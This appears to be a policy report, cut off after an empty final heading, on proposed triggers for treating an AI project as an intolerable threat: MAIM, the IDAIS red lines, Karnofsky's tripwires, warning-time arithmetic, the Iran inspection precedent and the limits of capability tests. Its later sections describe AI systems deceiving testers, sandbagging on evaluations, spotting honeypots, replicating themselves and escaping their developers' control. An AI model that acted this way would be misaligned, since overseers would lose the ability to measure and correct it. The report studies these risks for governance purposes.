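# Proposed criteria for when an AI project becomes an intolerable threat

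## What it means to call an AI project an intolerable threat

Several researchers and institutions have proposed conditions under which an artificial intelligence (AI) project would be dangerous enough to justify stopping it before it does any harm. They call these conditions "red lines", "tripwires" or "thresholds". This report uses "trigger" for any stated condition that, once met, justifies action against the project in the view of those who proposed it. Calling a project an intolerable threat means judging that letting it go ahead would be worse than the consequences of stopping it, which range from lost revenue to war.

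A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Warning time is the interval between when someone can first detect the trigger and when action can no longer succeed. A leading indicator, such as construction of an enormous datacentre, appears before the dangerous change. A lagging indicator, such as a sudden jump in the capabilities of a rival's systems, appears only once the change is under way or complete.

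### The parts of a project and how people test its products

An AI project consists of people, chips, data and model weights. The people are mostly researchers and engineers. The chips are specialised processors, which developers install by the thousand in datacentres. The data are the text, code and images from which a system learns, and the weights are the numbers that this learning adjusts; together they make up the finished model, so that a thief who copies them has the model. Outsiders can see some of these parts far better than others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect satellites to find an undeclared datacentre easily, whereas weights are a computer file. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.)

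A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. The term describes a model's rank, not its danger, and this year's frontier models will soon be ordinary. Developers and government institutes learn what a model can do by running capability evaluations, which test particular abilities, often harmful ones. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes a range of tests for one such ability, helping an amateur make a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal experiment would tell ordinary people to produce and release the weapon, half of them with the model's help and half without, but nobody can run it. Evaluators could instead have volunteers do laboratory work of similar difficulty on a harmless substitute. As of 2024, they most often ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

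When a model fails a simple test, that is reassuring because the real task is harder. For the same reason, a pass is only weak evidence that the model can do the real task. Tests can also understate a model's ability if evaluators don't do enough to bring out its best performance (known as elicitation), such as by changing the prompt, training it a little further or giving it better tools. They can overstate its ability if it has memorised similar problems.

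### Who might act, and how

Writers on war separate preemptive action, which answers an imminent danger such as an army massing at the border, from preventive action, which answers a danger expected later. Nearly everything proposed about AI is preventive, since a half-trained model has not yet harmed anyone. The distinction matters because many people who would accept a first strike against an imminent attack would reject one against a distant possibility, but writers on AI tend to use the two words interchangeably. People have seriously considered preventive action against a new technology before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

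*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder for rival states that starts with espionage and goes on to covert sabotage of training, open cyberattacks on datacentres or their power supply, physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. The paper says physical attacks are probably unnecessary. It also points out that a state able to threaten sabotage can use the threat to demand inspections, so it need not rely on spies alone.

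A coalition of states could do similar things to enforce a treaty. A developer's own government has gentler tools, including registration, audits and an order to stop. The developer can hold back a release, guard its weights better or pause. More speculatively, people could defend themselves with AI systems they trust, which would detect and block a dangerous project's actions without anyone having to shut the project down. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a related but more modest idea, an AI inspector that examines a facility's code on site and reports only whether the facility complies, so that commercial and military secrets aren't revealed.

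### The two-way threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives an unusually explicit argument for why outsiders would intervene. It starts from the premise that no authority stands above states, so each tries not to fall too far behind the others. A far stronger AI could upset the balance of power more than any single weapon, because its owner could use it to speed up the invention of all later weapons. At the extreme, one state would hold a "strategic monopoly" and could do as it liked with its rivals, even nuclear-armed ones. The tempting way to reach that position is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next.

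If a rival pursues such a project and keeps control of what it builds, it will have the means to dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the AI threatens everyone, including the rival, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider this outcome "highly likely and the default" when a state runs the process at full speed. Outsiders cannot accept either outcome, so they gain nothing by waiting to see which one occurs. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will disable such a project beforehand, and that states which foresee this will hesitate to start one. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

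In this argument, the probability *p* that the rival keeps control of its AI hardly matters. If the project succeeds in building a far stronger AI, outsiders face a dominant rival with probability *p* and a runaway AI with probability 1 − *p*. Better safety work in the rival's laboratories raises *p*. That may be very good for humanity, but for a frightened neighbouring government it replaces some of the risk of a runaway AI with the risk of a dominant rival. The neighbour also cannot trust the rival to be careful on everyone's behalf. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials in a race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. They contrast this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

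The argument still has gaps. It applies only if the AI turns out to be far stronger, and the paper's chart of outcomes for an American crash programme includes a path on which the United States pulls ahead and keeps control but gains no decisive weapon. Beijing still treats the attempt as a grave provocation on that path. A close ally, which may already depend on the leading state for protection, also sees the first branch differently than an enemy does. Even if both branches are intolerable, an attack is not necessarily better, because it might itself start a war between nuclear powers. It is also disputed whether states could agree on a trigger and see it in time.

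If the two-way argument is roughly right, declared intentions are weak evidence of whether a project is a threat. Nobody declares an intention to lose control, so a statement of intent is no evidence about that risk. A government that sincerely promises restraint may also change its mind, or lose an election, once it has the means to dominate. Outsiders are left to watch capability, meaning what the project's systems can do now and how quickly they are improving.

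This is an inference from the paper, not its own wording. Hendrycks and colleagues write that deterrence constrains the *intent* of superpowers, and they speak of limiting capabilities only for terrorists and other "rogue actors". The two framings are compatible, because the threat of sabotage influences a government's intentions, but the trigger for sabotage has to be something a spy or an inspector can observe. Purpose still matters, since the same chips can run a shopping assistant or train the next model. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections so that nobody bombs chips that are only running the shopping assistant.

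The scheme lacks an agreed trigger. According to the paper that proposes it, a state should expect sabotage if any rival *believes* that the state's project poses an unacceptable risk. The paper lists defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which have no tidy solution. A belief held inside a rival's intelligence service gives a developer little guidance on how to avoid sabotage. A stated trigger would give both sides the same condition to check.

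### Where the candidate triggers came from

People proposed such conditions before MAIM, and the first widely read proposal based them on hardware and computing power, without mentioning capabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of AI for about twenty years, published the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) in response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The article called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Its triggers were a large cluster of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI) or a training run above a limit on computing power that would fall over the years as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, the article argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

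Yudkowsky's reasoning uses only one half of the two-way threat. He believes that anyone who builds a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions will lose control of it and everyone will die, so it makes no difference who builds it or why. Many readers took the article as a call for nuclear strikes. He denied this on Twitter, in posts that a forum commenter copied into *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, and said he meant conventional strikes, even on a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. He also said that states must announce in advance what will make them use force, and he blamed both world wars on a lack of such clarity. He granted that treaties normally bind only their signatories and that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, but he cited Israel's 1981 destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

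It is doubtful how far that precedent applies to AI. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader noted that neither the 1981 raid nor Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria had led to war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, which is not the situation anyone worries about with AI.

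A year later the emphasis had moved from machines to behaviour. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories of the resulting text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They named five things that no AI system should do:

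- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other four lines

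The signatories made the last item, deceiving testers, a trigger in its own right because an AI system that could do this would make every other trigger harder to detect. They proposed only peaceful means of enforcement. Governments would register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, developers would carry the burden of proof, and countries would have to pass an international audit to sell into global markets. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and the officials were enthusiastic. In IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, the participants specified that frontier developers must show their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross such lines.

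Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considered the question from the companies' side. (He discloses that he is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.) He defines an if-then commitment as a promise that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and that deployment or development will be delayed if they are not ready. In his example, a developer whose model could guide someone to a weapon of mass destruction may release it only if determined users reliably fail to get that help, and may store the weights only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them.

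Three months later came a list of capabilities for the "if" part. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, offers six, and stresses that they are provisional:

- advising a non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- raising the chemical or biological weapons programmes of moderately resourced states to the level of a well-funded team of top experts
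- making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper for a given effect
- raising the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state to the level of the leading intelligence services
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities
- automating AI research and development, or dramatically accelerating it

This list omits autonomous replication, which came first on the Beijing list, and includes persuasion, which the Beijing signatories had not listed as such. The two lists, both careful attempts within one year to identify what is most dangerous about AI, overlap on weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement but differ on the rest.

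The latest and broadest of these efforts is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which its organisers launched on 22 September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. The signatories ask governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported more than 200 signatories at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and predicted that turning the call into action would be difficult. Hendrycks also signed, so the people who write about treaties and those who write about sabotage overlap.

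The campaign endorses no particular triggers and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them. Its examples include bans on uses and bans on behaviours, a distinction explained in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site. A ban on a use restricts people, for example by forbidding a government to deploy AI for mass surveillance even though the system could do it. A ban on a behaviour restricts the system's design, so that it refuses to help with a biological weapon whatever its user types. The campaign's examples of forbidden uses include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, autonomous weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and AI that impersonates humans. Its forbidden behaviours include the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. The Future Society,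 one of the organisations behind the campaign, has since grouped the dangers in more detail in *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). Its headings include loss of control, cyberattack, chemical to nuclear threats, critical infrastructure and human rights.

Few of the Global Call's examples would justify stopping a foreign AI project, though most would make sensible laws. For example, no state would sabotage a datacentre because a chatbot pretends to be human, even though that does harm.

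### Safeguards inside, intervention from outside

A finding that a model can help a novice build a biological weapon can lead to very different responses. Inside a company, it can mean that engineers must strengthen the model's refusals and secure its weights before release, while a foreign government might treat it as grounds for sabotage. Much of the confusion about triggers comes from using conditions written to decide when a company needs more safeguards to decide when sabotage is justified.

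Karnofsky's criteria show how much the choice of trigger depends on its purpose. He wants a trigger to rest on a plausible account of how harm would come about, to call for protections that are hard to put in place, to suggest a clear test, and to concern a capability that might arrive fairly soon. He also looks for a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Those figures are sensible when the remedy is delaying a product, but far too low when it is attacking a nuclear-armed state. His criteria don't require that outsiders be able to observe the trigger, because he assumes that a developer or cooperating evaluator with full access to the model will do the testing. He explicitly sets aside enforcement and transparency.

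Because no test is perfect, Karnofsky recommends that developers leave a buffer and act when evaluations suggest that a dangerous capability is near, rather than wait for proof that it is present. If the alarm is false, the developer loses some months and some money. But a foreign government that adopted the same buffer would attack projects that had not developed the dangerous capability and might never do so.

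Even companies' own frameworks set different responses for different levels of risk. Under OpenAI's framework as it stood in 2024, the company could not deploy a model that still scored "high" after mitigation, and could not further develop one that still scored "critical". OpenAI did not thereby concede that others might justly stop it by force. A laboratory that announces it has reached one of its own thresholds and has its safeguards in place is keeping its commitment.

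Safeguards against misuse and theft may well be enough for the laboratory's own government, which could enforce if-then commitments and step in only when a developer passes the threshold without those protections. They would not be enough for a rival state, on the argument of Hendrycks and colleagues, because the project's owner would still have full possession of the capability, which is the first of the two threats. Hendrycks and colleagues are also scornful of relying on voluntary restraint. Militaries want exactly the capabilities that such thresholds describe, they write, so a promise to halt on reaching one would not hold without verification and the threat of force.

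### The main candidates

Four triggers recur often enough, and involve large enough dangers, to be serious candidates for outside intervention. The first is automated AI research, in which AI systems do AI research and development with little or no human labour. The second is autonomous replication, in which an AI system pays for or otherwise obtains new computers, copies itself to them, and keeps running without human help. The third is a decisive capability lead, an advantage in AI large enough for its holder to overpower every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. The fourth is serious help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, which is judged by uplift, the added chance of completing a harmful task with an AI system compared with the other tools available.

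The alternative is to base the trigger on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because outsiders can notice the chips and buildings needed for a very large training run before the model exists. This option is closest to what Yudkowsky proposed in 2023.

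## What a trigger needs in order to be usable in time

A government that adopts one of these triggers has to recognise when a rival has met it, and early enough to do something about it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded) worked out much of what this takes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He started from the general theory of deterrence, which is about discouraging an opponent by attaching a cost to some action, and turned it into a checklist of seven conditions. Four of them concern the threat and how the opponent weighs it. The other three concern the red line:

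- nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the line
- the threatening state can monitor the line
- the threatening state can communicate the line clearly

Abecassis illustrates the checklist with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the line is the start of a large-scale attack. China can't invade without starting an attack, an invasion fleet is very hard to hide, and both governments know what an invasion is. The line easily meets all three conditions because it coincides with the action the United States wants to prevent.

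An AI trigger has to be some step before the danger itself, because once a dominant or runaway AI exists, it may be too late to stop it. Having to use an earlier step makes each condition hard to meet.

On X, Hendrycks gave the example of a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. A rival could perhaps keep a few dozen people to approve experiments, get most of the speed, and truthfully say that its research was not fully automated. The trigger would then fail the first condition. Abecassis considers setting the trigger earlier, when a developer builds models that could make up such a fleet. But AI capabilities tend to advance together. A developer trying to build the best programming assistant on the market will probably also make a better AI researcher, so the earlier trigger would also cover ordinary commercial projects.

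The checklist's three conditions guard against missing a dangerous project, but they do not protect harmless ones. A rule that any new datacentre is grounds for attack would be absurd, yet it would satisfy all three, because nobody can build a frontier model without a datacentre, satellites can see one, and the rule is easy to state. A government therefore has to weigh separately how many harmless projects its trigger would catch.

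Monitoring is difficult even for the people who build the models. Abecassis points out that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A model's abilities also keep growing after its main training, through further training and scaffolding (software that gives the model tools and organises its work). A foreign government has the same uncertainties and must also rely on spies, who may report what the developers believe about a model rather than what it can do.

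### Adding up the delays

Abecassis doesn't list time as a separate condition, though much of his essay is about the lack of it. He borrows the word "breakout" from nuclear policy, where breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. He thinks the distance in AI could be extremely short between an acceptable use, such as autonomous software development, and a decisive weapon, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

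A simple sum makes this worry more definite. It is only bookkeeping, and neither Abecassis nor the people he is arguing with put it this way:

warning time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

Detection runs from when someone could first notice the trigger to when the responsible government does notice it. Deciding includes checking the report, consulting allies and getting a leader's approval. Acting includes preparing the sabotage or strike and carrying it out. Suppose, for illustration, that these three stages take 30, 30 and 14 days, or 74 days in all.

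| Warning time | In days | Compared with the 74 days needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 21 | 53 days too short |
| Two months | 61 | 13 days too short |
| Three months | 91 | 17 days to spare |
| Six months | 182 | 108 days to spare |

A process that takes six months leaves time to act, but one that takes three weeks is over before anyone notices it. Even instant detection wouldn't help in the three-week case, because deciding and acting still take 44 days. A government could save time by choosing its response in advance, but it might then attack based on a first, unchecked report.

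The length of the process is also only an upper limit on the warning time. Suppose a six-month automated research process passes the point of no return halfway through, because by then the AI systems can defend themselves or someone has copied them elsewhere. The warning time is then 91 days, and the time to spare falls from 108 days to 17.

Climbing an escalation ladder also takes time. If a government needs another 44 days to decide on and carry out each further step, its first three actions come on days 74, 118 and 162, and its fourth on day 206, after the six months are over. This matters because Abecassis expects early attempts to fall short. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States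 and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and he has yet to see even physical strikes halt AI development. Still, a partly successful attack sets the project back and so postpones the deadline, which leaves more time for the next attack.

### Iran's uranium as a comparison

Nuclear inspectors have a much easier job than AI inspectors would, so Iran is a good case for seeing how much monitoring can settle. Its critics did not impose the comparison on MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, themselves liken the scheme to American preemption of Iran's nuclear development. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety.)

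Enriching uranium means raising its share of the isotope U-235, and a bomb needs about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, estimated Iran's stock to a tenth of a kilogram. Its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, reports an estimated 408.6 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 17 May, up from 274.8 kg on 8 February. The underground plant at Fordow was producing more than 34 kg a month. *Iran Builds Up Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stockpile Despite Nuclear Talks* (Norman, 2025) reports that the May stock was enough for ten weapons by an IAEA measure. That is about 41 kg each, so Fordow was adding a weapon's worth roughly every five weeks, though the material still needed further enrichment. An analyst can calculate a breakout time from figures like these and a count of the centrifuges.

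Inspectors can also check the figures against each other, because uranium that goes into a plant has to come out again. From February to May 2025, the Fordow centrifuges that made the 60% material took in 560.3 kg of uranium gas. They produced 166.6 kg enriched to up to 60% and 396.9 kg of less enriched leftovers, so the total output matches the input to within 1%. AI capability can't be checked this way, because a model can gain an ability from better scaffolding without depleting any stock of material.

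Detection was also quick. The IAEA carried out near-daily inspections before the attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. IAEA inspectors were last at Fordow on 10 June 2025, and Israel began bombing on 13 June. The United States joined later.

Yet governments disagreed about whether Iran had crossed the line. On 25 March, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one (FactCheck.org, *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability*). In June, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had a secret plan to turn its uranium into a weapon and would have a test device within months (Jewish Insider, *Trump dismisses Gabbard’s earlier assessment that Iran wasn’t building nuclear weapons*, 2025).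 President Trump said that Iran was "very close" to a weapon, despite Gabbard's testimony (Axios, *Trump dismisses Gabbard's testimony on Iran nukes*, 2025). Gabbard said that she and the president agreed.

Part of the trouble was that they were talking about different thresholds. Sherman (2025), fact-checking Trump's claim that Iran was "weeks away" from a bomb, found that Iran was close to having bomb-grade uranium, but that experts' estimates for a launch-ready bomb ranged from months to two years. A decision to build a bomb is a third threshold, and a stock of uranium is little evidence of it. In February 2021, Iran had also stopped the IAEA from monitoring activities that could contribute to designing a nuclear explosive. Although inspectors could measure the material very well, they couldn't measure most of what was in dispute.

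The 2015 nuclear deal set an agreed line by limiting Iran to 3.67% enrichment, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran abandoned its commitments in stages from 2019. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021, four years before the bombing.

Acting on the trigger then badly disrupted the monitoring. The IAEA's next report under the same title (September 2025) estimates the 60% stock at 440.9 kg on the day the attacks began, and says the agency had since lost its unbroken record of where the material was ("continuity of knowledge"). On 12 June, Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day but cancelled when the bombing started. They have still not inspected it, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

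The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, when nobody outside the country could verify what it had. By November the IAEA could not establish the state or location of the 440.9 kg, or locate a further 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* that the agency had been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant, and that its board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Iran on 19 November to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites. The detection delay in the sum above had grown from a few days to more than seventeen months.

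If a government lets inspectors into its AI datacentres and someone then bombs those datacentres, the government is unlikely to let the inspectors back in, so a trigger that depends on inspection may work only once.

### Progress with no obvious crossing point

Agreeing on whether a line has been crossed looks harder for AI than it was for Iran, where people could argue about it even though they knew the size of the uranium stock in kilograms. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can move towards superintelligence gradually, without any one moment that clearly calls for a response. Abecassis makes the same objection. Strategists use the term "salami slicing" for the tactic of taking steps so small that none of them seems to justify a response. AI developers could do this without intending to.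 Abecassis expects AI's contribution to AI research to grow smoothly, and a government that did nothing when AI made research 40% faster would struggle to explain why it was attacking at 50%.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence recursion, where they draw their line, is distinct from the AI-assisted research that companies do today. They say that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation without human help. This answers part of the objection, since the difference is real and officials could recognise a clear case if they saw one. But before a laboratory reaches that point, it will pass through many arrangements in which people and AIs share the research, and these all look the same from outside the datacentre.

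In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a deterrence specialist at RAND whose work Abecassis used for his checklist, draws a more comforting conclusion from gradual progress. He expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields. Many advantages would take years to become tangible, because scientific discoveries would still need validating and goods would still need manufacturing. No single step would give anyone absolute dominance, so none would justify an attack. He admits that governments might act on a belief in a sudden jump even if that belief were false.

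The two main complaints about triggers are in tension. If progress is slow and smooth, it is hard to say when a rival has crossed the line, but there is plenty of time to argue about it. Sudden progress may make the crossing obvious but leaves no time. The hardest case is years of gradual automation that nobody feels able to object to, followed by a rapid final stretch.

Abecassis thinks it plausible that a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which they say is plenty of time to disrupt it. This is only half convincing, because with the delays assumed above, two months is too short and three months barely enough. Hendrycks and Khoja also write in the same essay that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after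 undertaking machine-speed AI research". If so, rivals have much less time to respond than it takes to reach superintelligence.

Their fallback is better. If recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to be a workable line, they say, states can commit to earlier lines with wider margins. Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion, though he would draw the line even earlier, at advanced chip factories or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. The two sides therefore agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. But choosing an earlier line means conceding that the original one may come too late, and it gains time by catching more projects that would never have become dangerous. Abecassis accepts that his version would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

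### Does the line have to be precise?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply, more fundamentally, that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. It depends on how a rival perceives the risk, which a government can influence with a precise line, deliberate ambiguity or continuing talks. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws likewise use words such as "reasonable" and still constrain behaviour. But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat tied to an empty term like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not usefully shape a rival's expectations.

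As a point about deterrence, this seems right to me neither fully nor not at all.

The argument for ambiguity holds for the rival but not for the government that has to act. A rival who doesn't know where the line is can't creep up to just short of it, so ambiguity may be a good answer to salami slicing. Abecassis's example, the American policy of "strategic ambiguity" on Taiwan, supports this. But that policy is ambiguous about how the United States would respond, and it would be clear to everyone whether an invasion had happened.

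Unlike the AI case, the cyberattack and the lawsuit allow a response afterwards. A president can take weeks to decide whether a blackout was bad enough to retaliate, and a court hears a case after the act. Hendrycks and Khoja insist that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because states disrupt the project beforehand. A government planning to do this can leave its rival unsure of the rule, but its own officials need a fairly definite one. Otherwise they will spend the warning time arguing about what the rule is, much as officials argued about Iran.

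Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all other communication fails, the rival will learn from the first acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line. It might, but each act uses up some of the warning time, and the rival may misread it. Wildeford and Delaney worry that the United States could mistake a Chinese threat for a bluff.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had warned that threats over such unclear conditions could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near-paranoid intensity. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and the risk of miscalculation come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't make the trigger easier to detect.

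### Threatening a rival in order to inspect it

Abecassis objects that the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* to win inspections by threatening sabotage is circular. A state is supposed to carry out the threat when a rival crosses the line, but it can't tell whether the rival has crossed it without those inspections. The only alternative he sees is to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as harmless AI projects or even targets outside AI. He calls this blackmail, expects states to resist it, and says that anything learned this way would need very careful checking.

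Hendrycks and Khoja's essay suggests a reply to the circularity, though it doesn't mention the problem by name. States already spy on each other's AI projects, security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax", and deterrence can begin with what states can do alone and later develop into international verification. On this view, a government needs only enough knowledge to be suspicious before it makes a threat, and inspections then supply the rest.

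A government could also threaten to act if a rival refuses inspections. A refusal is easy to see and define, so it meets the second and third conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this when they say that a rival gives "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions if it ignores demands for transparency and hardens its projects against attack.

This does break the circle, but a refusal shows that a rival doesn't want inspectors, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and it told the IAEA, according to JNS, that inspections could not resume until the American military threat was lifted. Iran had already been bombed, so a threat that nobody has yet carried out might work better. Even so, a government that suspects inspectors of helping to choose targets has a reason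 to refuse them whether or not it has anything to hide.

### What tests of a model can establish

Even if the inspectors get in and can run any test they like on the models, they can show that a model has a dangerous capability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a successful test sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities. If a model finds a certain class of software vulnerability, it can do at least that, but if it fails, the testers may just not have elicited the capability well enough.

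One example is CyberSecEval 2, a test that included buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of these flaws. Researchers on Project Naptime then put the same model in better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. An inspector who relied on the first result would have reported that the capability was almost absent.

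How thoroughly evaluators must draw out a model's abilities depends on the danger. If the danger is misuse by people, evaluators only have to be better at this than the attackers, which Barnett and Thiergart think is feasible against amateurs but much harder against states. It becomes harder still if someone leaks or steals the weights, because the attackers can then experiment as freely as the evaluators. If the danger is an AI acting on its own, evaluators have to be better than the AI itself at finding its abilities, and it might use some that no human tester discovered.

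A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. One proposed remedy is to train the model on examples of the task until it performs as well as it can. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work for known kinds of software vulnerability, but not for undiscovered kinds, since there are no examples to train on. Another method is the honeypot, a staged situation in which the model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. If the model tries to do harm, something is wrong, but its not trying doesn't prove that it is safe, because it may have realised that it was being tested.

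Tests can also miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and tools released later can make an existing model more capable. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists both among the limits of evaluation, which it describes as necessary but not sufficient.

A test can therefore reveal a danger but can't rule one out. No test result would clear a developer accused of building something dangerous, and a rival that wants to believe the worst can always say that the testers didn't try hard enough. The IAEA is in a similar position with Iran, where it says it cannot rule out that declared nuclear material has been diverted, but inspectors could in principle settle that question again by finding and weighing the material.

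One option is to set the trigger at a precursor, an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. This works if the precursor comes first and the gap is wide enough. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways it could fail. The gap may be narrower than expected, so that the dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled test. Or both abilities may arrive together, for example because of one improvement in training or scaffolding, which leaves no warning. Forecasting from smaller models has similar problems, according to *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, because some abilities emerge only at larger scale and others follow a U-shaped curve as models grow.

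The time to detect a danger includes the wait between tests. A developer that tests every three months may not notice a new ability for three months, which is longer than the 74 days in the example. If AI systems are doing the research, models may also improve too fast for human evaluators to keep up. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a powerful misaligned model could cause a catastrophe during training or internal use, before any pre-release test. They conclude that evaluations "can indicate the latest point at which action must be taken". A government that needs 44 days to decide and act would have to learn of the danger at least 44 days before that point.

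## How automated AI research is defined as a trigger

Of the four main candidates, automated AI research is probably the one people propose most often. Hendrycks and colleagues built MAIM around it, Karnofsky and the Beijing signatories each listed a version of it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all set thresholds for it in their safety policies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" it internationally.

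The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, assessed that request and described two ways automated research could be dangerous. It could make dangers arrive sooner, perhaps much sooner, and it could reduce human oversight. The specific dangers IFP lists correspond closely to the other three triggers. Faster progress in biology would leave less time to prepare countermeasures against an engineered virus. Models that improve faster than a company's monitoring are more likely to escape its control, especially if a model inclined to do harm is in charge of building the next one. A company whose internal models are far ahead of everyone else's would gain a great deal of power.

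Automated AI research does not directly hurt anyone, but it could be a useful trigger because it comes before the harm. A government watching for it might have more time to act than if it waited for a weapon. The drawback is that the harm may never follow. IFP thinks that even full automation might only keep progress going at its present rate. Developers could run short of data, or gains on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

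People who propose this trigger define it as an activity (what a project is doing), an ability (what a model could do if asked), or a result (usually a rate of progress). The definition they choose largely determines who could tell that the trigger has been met, and when.

### Research without people as an activity

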